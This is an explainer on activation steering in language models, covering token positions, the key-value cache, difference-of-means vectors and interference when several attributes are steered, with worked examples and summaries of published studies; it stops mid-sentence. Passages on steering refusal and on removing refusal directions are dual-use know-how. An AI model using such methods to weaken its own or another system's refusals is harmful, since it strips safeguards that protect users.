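# Where to add a steering vector: token position and interference between steered attributes

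## Hidden states, steering vectors and token positions

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a vector to its internal states while it generates text, without changing the trained weights or the prompt. For example, someone who wants more truthful answers collects examples of truthful and untruthful text, finds a direction in the internal states that separates the two, and adds a vector in that direction. Other commonly steered attributes are refusal of harmful requests, verbosity, politeness and sentiment.

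A steering vector is added at a particular layer and token position. Researchers usually find the layer and the strength of the vector by a small search, as Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) observe in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. They mostly choose the token by a fixed-position rule, such as "the last token of the prompt", which ignores the attribute and the input's content. This becomes a concern when someone steers two attributes at once, because both vectors are then added at the same tokens.

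### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and formatting markers. A token position is a token's place in the whole sequence, counting the prompt and the generated text together. In the prompt "Is Earth flat?", "Is" sits at position 1, "Earth" at 2, "flat" at 3 and the question mark at 4, and the first word of the answer takes position 5. (Chat models wrap the prompt in formatting tokens, so in practice the last prompt token is often something like the line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.)

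For every token the model holds a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Write $h(l,p)$ for the vector at layer $l$ and position $p$. This is the hidden state; many papers call it an activation, or the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the revision as two steps, here with the symbols slightly changed:

$$\tilde h(l,p) = h(l,p) + \mathrm{Attn}_l\big(h(l,1),\dots,h(l,p)\big)$$

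$$h(l+1,p) = \tilde h(l,p) + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(\tilde h(l,p)\big)$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The MLP is a small neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state at position $p$ into probabilities for the token at position $p+1$. So the state at the question mark, position 4, produces the first word of the answer. A change at position 5 can only affect the words after that first word.

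### Causal attention and the key-value cache

Attention is causal, meaning that the attention step at position $p$ uses only positions 1 to $p$. Changing the hidden state at "flat" can therefore affect the hidden states at the question mark and throughout the answer, but not those at "Is" or "Earth".

In more detail, the model computes three vectors from each hidden state by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value, written $u$ here to keep it apart from the steering vector. The query at position $p$ meets the key of each available position $j$, and the match between the two sets how much of $j$'s value flows into $p$:

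$$a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_p = \frac{\sum_{j \le p} a_j\, u_j}{\sum_{j \le p} a_j}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $o_p$ is the output at position $p$ of one attention head, one of several that run in parallel in a layer. Adding a vector to the hidden state at $j$ shifts both $k_j$ and $u_j$. As Zhu and Zhu point out, steering a token therefore changes both how much later tokens attend to it and what information they get from it. These effects can oppose each other. For example, a vector may add useful content to a token's value but change its key so that later tokens attend to it very little.

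The model stores the keys and values it computes in the key-value cache and reuses them unchanged. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes two phases of this process. In the prefill phase, the model processes the prompt and caches a key and a value for every prompt token at every layer. In the generation phase, each step adds one key and one value per layer. The model compares the new token's query with the cached keys and uses the result to weight the cached values.

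Adding a vector to $h(l,p)$ at a prompt token during prefill changes that token's cached keys and values, but only from layer $l$ upward. Every token generated afterwards draws on the changed entries, so the addition doesn't need to be repeated. Steering the generated tokens, by contrast, requires a new addition at each step. Belitsky and colleagues describe how these additions accumulate. Each one affects the remaining layers and later tokens, which already carry additions of their own, and the combined effect of small additions can grow into what they call oversteering. They instead edit the cached keys and values once, after prefill, rather than the hidden states.

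Steering at one position can also affect later tokens through the generated text. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, steering only the last prompt token led the model to write "Sorry" and then continue with a refusal. The altered cache may have sustained the refusal, or the word "Sorry" may have, since responses that open this way tend to continue as refusals anyway. Their behavioural experiments don't separate these two effects.

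### Computing and adding a steering vector

The usual recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. Take a set $D^+$ of texts that show the attribute and a set $D^-$ of texts that lack it or show its opposite, run the model on all of them, record the hidden state at a chosen layer $l$ and a chosen token $e$, and subtract the averages. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering, gives this formula with an explicit index for layer and token:

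$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D^+}\big[h(l,e)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D^-}\big[h(l,e)\big]$$

Subtraction should cancel whatever the two sets have in common, such as topic, length and grammar, especially when the pairs are closely matched. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the answer letter at the end, where one letter stood for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. With such pairs, the vector might encode "A rather than B" instead of the behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses the same method and randomises which letter goes with the behaviour.

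The intervention itself is one addition:

$$h(l,p) \;\rightarrow\; h(l,p) + \alpha v$$

where $l$ is the layer, $p$ the position and $\alpha$ the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the attribute. With invented two-number states: if the examples with the attribute average to (3, 1) and the others to (1, 2), then $v$ is (2, −1), and steering a state of (0, 4) with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves it to (1, 3.5).

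Too large an $\alpha$ makes the text incoherent, so most of the tuning effort goes into finding the largest value that keeps it coherent. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) looked for the layer and strength that expressed a writing style most strongly while keeping the average coherence score from a judge model at 75 out of 100 or higher. The right $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$, so its value means little on its own. In the same experiments, the search for raw difference vectors started from strengths of 1 to 5, while combinations of unit-length vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, used an $\alpha$ of 30 or 58, depending on the layer.

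Some methods remove a direction instead of adding one. They still fit the formula, because removing the component of $h$ along a unit vector $v$ is the same as adding $\alpha v$ with $\alpha = -(h \cdot v)$. The strength $\alpha$ then differs from token to token, whereas in ordinary additive steering it is usually fixed. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observe that a large body of work either steers one position or uses the same coefficient at every position it steers.

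### Extraction position and intervention position

Each formula has its own token position. The extraction position $e$ is the token whose hidden states we use to compute the vector. The intervention position $p$ is the token whose hidden state we change when we run the model with steering. The two positions can differ, and often they must, because the example texts used for extraction may contain tokens with no counterpart in a new prompt. Panickssery and colleagues extract at the answer letter and add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Subbiah and colleagues average over all the tokens of a response, so they have no single extraction position.

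Papers often fail to distinguish how a steering vector is extracted from how it is added. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* presents its procedure as that of Panickssery and colleagues. The extraction matches, but the intervention it describes adds the vector only at the last token position. Someone comparing the two papers' results under the shared name "Contrastive Activation Addition" would be comparing different interventions.

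The position a steering vector is extracted from can greatly change its effect, even when the injection position is fixed. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice tasks, with four models and three contrasts. It compares a vector extracted at the end of the scenario text, before the question and answer choices, with one extracted just before the answer. Both were injected at the same layer and the same pre-answer token. The paper measures how far steering moved the model's probabilities over the answer options using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The end-of-scenario vector moved them 91.5% less than the pre-answer vector did, and rescaling it to the same length didn't restore the effect. Injecting it at the token it came from didn't help either, in a check on four representative set-ups.

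A poor result at some token has at least two possible explanations. The token may be a bad place to add the vector, or the vector may have been extracted from a bad position. An experiment that changes both positions together can't separate these explanations, so when a paper claims that a certain token "works best", it is worth checking whether the positions were varied independently. A poor result at the end of the scenario in such an experiment shows only that this kind of vector fails to express the relevant information, which may still be present there.

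### Measuring interference between attributes

Cross-attribute interference is an unwanted change in one attribute caused by steering another, including the loss of effect when both vectors are active. Geometry gives good reason to expect some interference. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than $d$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap. How much interference a study finds depends on which of two quantities it measures.

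The cross-effect of A on B is the change in B's score when only A is steered. The lost gain of A is the part of A's improvement that disappears when B is steered too. Writing $s_A(\cdot)$ for the score on attribute A under a given intervention:

$$\text{cross-effect of A on B} = s_B(\text{A only}) - s_B(\text{none})$$

$$\text{lost gain of A} = s_A(\text{A only}) - s_A(\text{A and B})$$

The following scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, are invented.

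| Steering applied | Truthfulness | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 |
| Truthfulness only | 62 | 33 |
| Refusal only | 48 | 60 |
| Both | 56 | 49 |

Steering truthfulness alone lowers refusal from 40 to 33, a cross-effect of −7. The truthfulness vector raises the truthfulness score by 12 points by itself, but with the refusal vector also present the score is only 6 points above the baseline, so the lost gain is 6. Steering refusal alone lowers truthfulness by 2, which accounts for 2 of those points. The other 4 appear only when both vectors are present, so steering one attribute at a time would not reveal them.

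In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three open models and found 47 to 52 per model that they could steer reliably. To measure cross-effects, they steered each of these at five strengths and had a judge model score every output on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested showed a statistically significant cross-effect. The median significant effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. Effects can also be asymmetric. For example, in Google's Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. The researchers added their vectors at every prompt and generated token, so these figures indicate how common interference is but can't show whether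 a better choice of token would reduce it.

It is common to squeeze many cross-effects into one number. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods, define "entanglement" as the root mean square of the score changes on all the datasets outside the steered category:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

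where $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $n$ the number of such datasets. Squaring throws away the sign. A gain of 0.06 on one dataset and a loss of 0.08 on another (invented figures again) give an entanglement of about 0.07, and so would two losses of the same sizes. High entanglement means that a lot moved, and one has to look at the separate scores to see whether the model got worse.

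Subbiah and colleagues measured lost gain by steering two writing traits together in two models, using five ways of combining the vectors. The average trait score fell by 15.7 to 40.1 points out of 100 relative to steering one trait alone. Not all of this drop is interference. One of the five methods averages the two vectors when they share a layer, which halves the strength of each, and a half-strength vector would probably have less effect even on its own. Putting each vector on its own layer at full strength still lowered the score by 26.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 18.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. But coherence under that method was only 40.5 and 47.7, so part of the drop may come from incoherent text. A clean measurement of interference needs the same $\alpha$ for A with and without B, and a check that the output is still readable.

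### The tests behind the scores

Five tests supply most of the scores in work on steering several attributes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, use all of them:

- TruthfulQA measures truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions, either by multiple choice (scores labelled MC1 and MC2) or by comparing written answers with reference answers.
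- BBQ measures social bias with multiple-choice questions that probe demographic stereotypes; higher accuracy means less bias.
- AlpacaEval measures instruction following as a win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a reference model, here OpenAI's older text-davinci-003.
- Sorry-Bench measures refusal of unsafe requests, scored by a judge model.
- HelpSteer supplies prompts for rating helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, here from 0 to 4 with GPT-4o as the judge; lower verbosity counts as better.

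Jiang and colleagues look for trade-offs by pairing TruthfulQA with BBQ, and AlpacaEval with Sorry-Bench. The two scores in each pair come from different prompts. A drop on BBQ under truthfulness steering therefore shows that the vector disturbs answers to bias questions, but not that any single answer became both truer and more biased. In HelpSteer, by contrast, the judge rates all three attributes on the same response.

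## Where standard methods add the vector, and why

The methods that most later work builds on date from 2023 and 2024, and they differ in where they add the vector. Some add it near the start of the prompt, some at every generated token, and one at both ends of the prompt. Each method uses the same rule for choosing positions regardless of the attribute being steered.

### Four early rules

Activation Addition adds its vectors at the front of the prompt. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) compute these vectors from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter prompt to the length of the longer one, run the model on both, and subtract the hidden states at one layer, position by position, which gives a short sequence of vectors, one per token. When the model runs on a user's prompt, the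 method aligns this sequence with a chosen position, which Panickssery and colleagues describe as the first token. It then multiplies each vector by the steering strength and adds it to the corresponding hidden state.

In longer pairs, the alignment can match words that don't correspond. For example, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" both start with "I", and because attention is causal, the difference there is zero. From the second token on, the subtraction compares "talk" with "do", then "about" with "not". Adding these vectors still steered the model, which continued "I went up to my friend and said" with talk of weddings.

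Adding the vector at only the first few token positions can work well. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, a "wedding" vector added at the best layer steered the topic over 90% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 2%.

Inference-Time Intervention steers towards truthfulness while the model writes its answer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, add vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads rather than to the whole hidden state. They join each TruthfulQA question to a true or a false answer and record every head's output at the last token of the pair. For each head they train a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones, and they keep the $K$ heads whose classifiers do best. (The best head reached 83.3% on held-out pairs.) Steering then shifts the output $x$ of each chosen head:

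$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

It is less clear which tokens receive the shift, because the formula has no position index. Li and colleagues illustrate the computation on the last token and repeat it for each next-token prediction, which suggests that they steer the last prompt token and then each generated token. Turner and colleagues say the method adds the same vector at all sequence positions. The two descriptions differ only about the prompt tokens before the last one. On either reading, the method takes the vector from the end of a finished answer and adds it to states where the answer is incomplete or hasn't begun.

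Contrastive Activation Addition adds its vector at every token after the prompt because of how the vector is made. Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of contrast pairs, which reduces the noise that a single pair would leave. If the vector mostly encodes the behaviour itself, there is less reason to expect it to work especially well at one position, and it should push the model generally towards one class of outputs. This argument about noise is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether some generated tokens influence the behaviour more than others.

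Taken literally, a rule to steer only after the prompt also leaves the first word of the answer unsteered, because the model predicts that word from the hidden state at the last prompt token. In a chat model, this depends on whether the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn count as part of the prompt. Later papers don't always follow the rule. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies the method to models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but describes adding the vector at every token position.

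Representation fine-tuning learns its intervention by training instead of computing it from averages. *ReFT* (2024) intervenes on a set number of tokens at the start of the prompt and a set number at the end. With two of each, a ten-token prompt gets interventions at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10, and a hundred-token prompt at 1, 2, 99 and 100. The model's own weights stay frozen. *HEFT* (2025), a later paper on fine-tuning, describes the best-known version, LoReFT, which rewrites a few coordinates of the hidden state:

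$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + R^{\top}\big(t(h) - Rh\big)$$

Each row of the learned matrix $R$ is a direction. $Rh$ gives the state's coordinates along those directions, and $t(h)$ gives their learned target values, which depend linearly on $h$. If $R$ has only one row, LoReFT adds a fixed vector with a strength that depends on the hidden state. The input's content therefore affects the size of the change but not the token positions where it is applied.

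### The rule is fixed, the number of tokens isn't

Most of the methods above add their vector at more than one token, although a common summary says that steering methods add it at one fixed token, usually the last. Contrastive Activation Addition may steer hundreds of tokens in a long answer. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) observe that most steering methods apply the same strength to all tokens and all inputs. In their example, a vector for the concept "pear" applied at uniform strength makes pears turn up in the text even when the prompt has nothing to do with fruit.

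What these methods share is a fixed-position rule, however many tokens it picks. Someone steering politeness and someone steering truthfulness would use the same positions, even if the tokens that matter differ between the two. (Choosing tokens at random would be just as blind.)

### Reasons for using the last prompt token

Many researchers use the last prompt token because it is the only prompt token that can attend to the entire prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* gives this reason for extracting vectors at the last token.

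The last token also exists in every input. A fixed position, such as position 12, might hold a noun in one prompt and a comma in another, and a short prompt may not have a position 12. In a chat model the last token is usually the same formatting token every time, so differences between its hidden states come from the context and not from the token itself. This makes averages over many prompts easier to interpret.

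Adding the vector at the last prompt token also helps because a change there affects the first generated word directly, while a change to an earlier prompt token can reach that word only through attention.

Finally, researchers often extract their vectors at the last prompt token. Gao and colleagues, for example, do this for all four of the extraction methods they test. Adding a vector back at the position it came from seems natural, since the states there resemble those that produced it.

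Of these four reasons, access to the whole prompt mainly supports extracting a vector at the last token, because extraction requires a state that contains the relevant information. Intervention requires a state that later computation will use, and an earlier token could work if the model attends to it strongly. The scaling paper extracts at the last token but adds the vector at every position. More importantly, all four reasons apply equally to every attribute, so they make the last token a sensible default without showing that it is the best choice for a particular attribute, such as refusal or verbosity.

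### Four rules and their strength limits

In May 2026, Gao and colleagues compared four position rules in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open chat models from Google and Meta. They used difference-of-means vectors for 100 concepts, such as "HTML/CSS attributes", and generated up to 32 tokens per answer. A judge model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. For each rule, they set the maximum strength to the smallest value at which most cases began to produce corrupted text.

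| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Comparing position rules at equal strength is therefore close to meaningless. A strength of 5 is the limit for all-prompt steering, but only a tenth of the limit for steering the last prompt token in Gemma and a sixteenth in Llama. A fair comparison has to tune the strength separately for each rule.

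The number of steered tokens can't fully explain the strength limits in the table. Gemma's limit drops from 50 to 5 when steering extends from the last prompt token to the whole prompt, which would make sense if steering more tokens left less strength for each. But the third row shows the same limit for steering all output tokens, which can mean 32 additions, as for steering a single prompt token.

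Zhu and Zhu derive a formula that suggests what else matters. Suppose one intervention adds $\lambda r$ at every position in a set $S$, and another adds $\beta r$ at only one of those positions, $j$. The two contribute the same amount to an attention head's output, as long as the attention weights stay at their original values, when

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$. If all $k$ positions have equal weight, $\beta$ is simply $k\lambda$. But with two positions that receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, replacing both with the first takes a strength of $4\lambda$, and replacing both with the second takes only $\tfrac{4}{3}\lambda$. The vector also changes the attention weights themselves, and the resulting error is at most proportional to how much adding $r$ once shifts the attention score. In a test on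 OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this value of $\beta$ gave the smallest average difference in attention output among the strengths tried.

On this account, the effect of steering a position depends on how much attention that position receives. If the model attends mostly to the prompt while it writes a short answer, steering 32 output tokens would have less effect than their number implies, which could explain the third row of the table. This is speculative, because Gao and colleagues set their limits by looking for corrupted text, not by measuring attention. The limits are also round numbers, chosen to set the range for later experiments, so the difference between 3 and 5 is weak evidence. A higher limit also doesn't make a rule better. The last prompt token can be steered at a strength of 50, but it may also need a high strength to have any effect, because the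 vector is added only once.

### The case for a single token

Zhu and Zhu (October 2026) make the strongest case for steering one fixed token. They start by comparing steering with prompting. An instruction such as "respond politely" appears once, before the answer, and can still guide all of it. If changing an existing prompt token could have the same effect as adding an instruction, steering might not need to continue throughout the answer.

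Their first theorem concerns one attention head. Take a prompt whose last token is $n$ and append one extra prompt token $c$. A later token with query $q$ attends to both. Now leave $c$ out and add a vector $r$ to the hidden state at $n$ instead. Let $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the learned matrices that turn hidden states into keys and values. The theorem says that if some direction $z$ changes the match between key and query without changing the value, then a suitable $r$ makes the head's output exactly the same:

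$$W_V z = 0 \;\text{ and }\; q \cdot W_K z \neq 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad o_{\text{steer}} = o_{\text{prompt}} \;\text{ for some } r$$

To see why, recall that a head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Tokens $n$ and $c$ together add $a_n u_n + a_c u_c$ to the first sum and $a_n + a_c$ to the second. The steered token can replace the pair if its new weight and value are

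$$a_n' = a_n + a_c, \qquad u_n' = \frac{a_n u_n + a_c u_c}{a_n + a_c}$$

With $a_n = 1$ and $a_c = 3$, for instance, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value three quarters of the way from $u_n$ to $u_c$. Moving the hidden state three quarters of the way from $h_n$ to $h_c$ gives the right value, because values are linear in the hidden state. The weight will usually be wrong, and adding a multiple of $z$ corrects it while leaving the value alone. Writing $w$ for $a_c/(a_n+a_c)$, the full construction is

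$$r = w\,(h_c - h_n) + \frac{\sqrt{d_k}\,\log\frac{a_n + a_c}{a_n} - w\, q\cdot W_K(h_c - h_n)}{q \cdot W_K z}\; z$$

The theorem assumes a single head in one layer, with no positional encoding or normalisation. It also assumes that the other hidden states stay fixed, whereas real steering changes the states in all later layers. A layer has many heads that share the same $r$, and Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head example in which each head has its own solution but no single $r$ works for both. The vector also depends on the prompt and query, so it can't be reused the way a difference-of-means vector can.

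### Why more tokens add constraints

The query changes with every generated token, so an $r$ built for one query may not work for the next. Zhu and Zhu show that it still works if the change in the query is perpendicular to two directions. The first is the difference between the keys of $c$ and $n$. A query change perpendicular to it preserves the relative attention on the two tokens, and therefore their average value. The second is $W_K r$, the shift in the steered token's key, which determines how much steering multiplies that token's weight. Keys often have around a hundred dimensions, so two constraints leave most query changes harmless. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of safe queries.

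Their second theorem extends the match to $m$ added prompt tokens and $k$ steered tokens that all receive the same $r$. An exact match for one query is still possible under the same condition on $z$. Keeping it for other queries is harder, because the relative attention on all $m + k$ tokens now has to stay the same. That gives up to $m + k - 1$ key differences, plus one direction for the steering itself, or $m + k$ constraints in total. Imitating a ten-token instruction by steering one token can therefore involve 11 constraints, and so can imitating a one-token instruction by steering ten. (There may be fewer, if some of the key differences are combinations of others.)

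Measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B are consistent with this account. As the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens rose, the space of safe query changes shrank and the mismatch in attention output tended to grow. The mismatch measurements used the model's actual attention, including the positional encoding and normalisation that the theorems leave out. However, the result concerns how faithfully steering imitates a prompt, and a poor imitation could still produce polite answers, so the behaviour needs a separate test.

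### Short steering in practice

For that test, Zhu and Zhu add an ordinary difference-of-means vector starting at the last prompt token and stop after a few tokens. They call this Prefix Steering, and its shortest form changes only the last prompt token. This vector is loosely linked to the theorem. On 100 safety examples, its direction had a positive cosine similarity with the constructed $r$, which indicates only partial alignment.

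The experiments compare steering one token, five tokens and the whole answer in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks concern refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness, and measure general capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The other two require the final answer to a maths problem to be either in a box or in plain text, and measure capability by whether the answer is correct. The experiments test both plain addition and COAST, an operator that rotates the hidden state to a chosen angle from the steering direction while keeping its length.

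Short steering often kept much of the behavioural effect of full steering and did less damage to capability. In a closer comparison on OLMo 3 7B, steering one token generally preserved the most capability, while steering five gave stronger control but reduced capability somewhat. Full steering gave stronger control in several settings. Prompting was also competitive with steering, performing well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering did better on refusal and plain-text answers.

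The formatting tasks are probably the most interesting, because the format only matters at the end of an answer that can be up to 4,096 tokens long. A short intervention at the start could still determine how the model writes the result after working through the problem. This counts against the idea that a vector must be present when the attribute shows.

This is weaker evidence for the last token in particular than it may seem, because every short intervention in the study starts there. The experiments compare durations and never compare the last prompt token with another single token. The tuning may also have disadvantaged full steering. For plain addition, the researchers chose from four strengths, each ten times the one before, and picked the setting with the strongest control that kept at least 80% of the original capability. The best strength for steering a whole answer could easily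 lie between two of those values. The researchers also steered only one attribute at a time, so the results don't show whether two vectors could be added at that one token without interfering with each other.

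## How two vectors added at the same token disturb each other

Two vectors added at the same token can weaken each other because their directions overlap and because the model rescales each hidden state before using it. *MSRS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their multi-subspace paper, states that steering several attributes at the same token can cause interference, but doesn't derive this. The worked examples below derive it with invented numbers and show when moving one vector to another token would help.

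### Overlapping directions

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Later layers express attribute A in proportion to the first number and attribute B in proportion to the second, so A's reading direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). The steering vectors $v_A = (1, -0.3)$ and $v_B = (-0.3, 1)$ match these directions imperfectly, and each is added at strength 2.

Adding only A's vector changes the state by (2, −0.6), which raises A by 2 and lowers B by 0.6. Adding both vectors changes it by (1.4, 1.4). A now gains 1.4 instead of 2, a loss of 30%, and so does B. Writing $r_A$ for A's reading direction, the general rule is

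$$\text{gain of A} = \alpha_A\, r_A\cdot v_A + \alpha_B\, r_A\cdot v_B$$

The second term is the cross-effect of B on A. In a linear model like this one, adding B changes A's gain by exactly that cross-effect, so you could measure all the interference by steering each attribute alone. Any loss that appears only when both vectors are present must come from something non-linear.

Stronger steering can repair this kind of loss. Raising both strengths from 2 to about 2.86 brings both gains back to 2. But the right strength for each attribute now depends on the strengths of the others. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, points out that this makes tuning a combinatorial problem.

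The rule contains $r_A \cdot v_B$, not $v_A \cdot v_B$, so perpendicular steering vectors can still interfere. For example, $v_A = (1, 0.3)$ and $v_B = (-0.3, 1)$ are perpendicular, but adding both at strength 2 raises A by 1.4 and B by 2.6, because $v_B$ lowers A and $v_A$ raises B.

In experiments on personality traits, making the steering vectors perpendicular to each other did not remove their side effects on other traits. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered the Big Five traits one at a time in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, using both the original vectors and fully perpendicular versions. A judge model scored the answers for each trait from 1 to 5, and they measured each effect as the difference between the scores under positive and negative steering. In Llama, the original openness vector changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5,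 while the perpendicular version changed them by 2.9 and −3.0. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the largest side effect shrank in seven but was still at least 2 points in nine, and fluency also fell.

The judge is another possible explanation, besides imperfect reading directions. It may rate an open, curious answer as less neurotic whichever vector produced it, and changing the vectors would not remove that effect. Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait at a time, so their results measure cross-effects but not lost gain.

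Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, give more direct evidence that overlap between attributes only partly explains how they affect each other. In six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they represented each behaviour by two directions, removed one behaviour's directions from the hidden states, and measured how far the model's preference (for example, between refusing and complying) moved on prompts for another behaviour. Pairs with more overlap tended to affect each other more, but some high-overlap pairs barely interacted and some low-overlap pairs interacted strongly.

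The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the directions for refusing deceptive requests affected many other refusal categories, while removing those for explicit sexual content had a more local effect. Large effects tended to come from behaviours whose directions lay close to those that carried the final decision to refuse or comply. This resembles the rule above, where what matters is how far one attribute's vector lies along the direction that determines the other's outcome. But Sharma and colleagues removed directions instead of adding them, which they describe as a stronger intervention than ordinary steering.

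### Overlap in real steering vectors

Ghasemi and colleagues measured the angles between difference-of-means vectors for conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so they partly cancel when added. The vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a similarity of 0.46, so they partly reinforce each other. The same pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and opposed at another, so the choice of layer affects which attributes interfere.

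The vectors' lengths also matter. Among personality traits in the same model, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. If B's vector in the first example were 2.8 times longer, adding both vectors at strength 2 would reduce A's gain from 2 to 0.32, a loss of 84%, while B would lose only 11%. Scaling the vectors to equal length removes this imbalance but leaves the overlap.

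The gains from adding several vectors together shrank quickly in the tests. The table shows how much the average score for the steered attributes, on a scale of 0 to 10, rose above the unsteered model's score. ToneBank covers five conversational tones, and TraitFactory here covers deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy.

| Model and benchmark | One attribute | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
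| Llama-3.2-3B, ToneBank | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TraitFactory | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ToneBank | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TraitFactory | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToneBank | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TraitFactory | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Some of this decline has causes other than interference. The researchers chose the largest strength that kept the text coherent separately for each combination, so each vector may have been weaker when combined with others. The scores are also hard to compare between columns. Each column averages over every combination of the five tones, so each tone counts equally and the unsteered score should stay about the same. On ToneBank in Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered score rose from 3.80 with one attribute to 5.06 with two, which suggests that the judge's ratings depend on how many attributes it rates at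 once. The unsteered score is steadier between two and three attributes, and the gains still fell in five of the six rows.

Two vectors can also overlap in something that neither is meant to control. If the examples for both attributes happen to be more formal than their opposites, both vectors will contain some formality. Suppose $v_A = (1, 0, 0.5)$ and $v_B = (0, 1, 0.5)$, where the third number is formality. Adding both at strength 2 gives A and B their full gains of 2, but also raises formality by 2.

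In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced such contamination deliberately and showed that it can be large. For ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, they drew about 90% of the example texts from a single topic. They computed each vector as the concept's average state minus the average over all concepts. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of that topic. The benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines concept, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised it to 0.583, so the overrepresented topic very likely caused the drop.

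### Rescaling before attention and the MLP

Even vectors without any overlap can weaken each other. The layer equations given earlier leave out a normalisation step: most current models rescale the hidden state before attention uses it and again before the MLP does. In its simplest form, this step divides the state by its length:

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Real models also multiply the result by a constant and by learned weights, which doesn't change the argument.

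If a state and two steering vectors each have length 10 and are at right angles to one another, adding one vector gives a state of length $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$. After rescaling, that vector contributes $10/14.1 \approx 0.71$. Adding both vectors gives a length of $\sqrt{300} \approx 17.3$, and each contributes 0.58. Each vector's effect is therefore 18% smaller than it would be alone, even though the two are at right angles. The original state, which carries the content of the prompt, also shrinks from 1 to 0.58.

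For $k$ perpendicular vectors of length $m$ added to a state of length $n$, each one contributes

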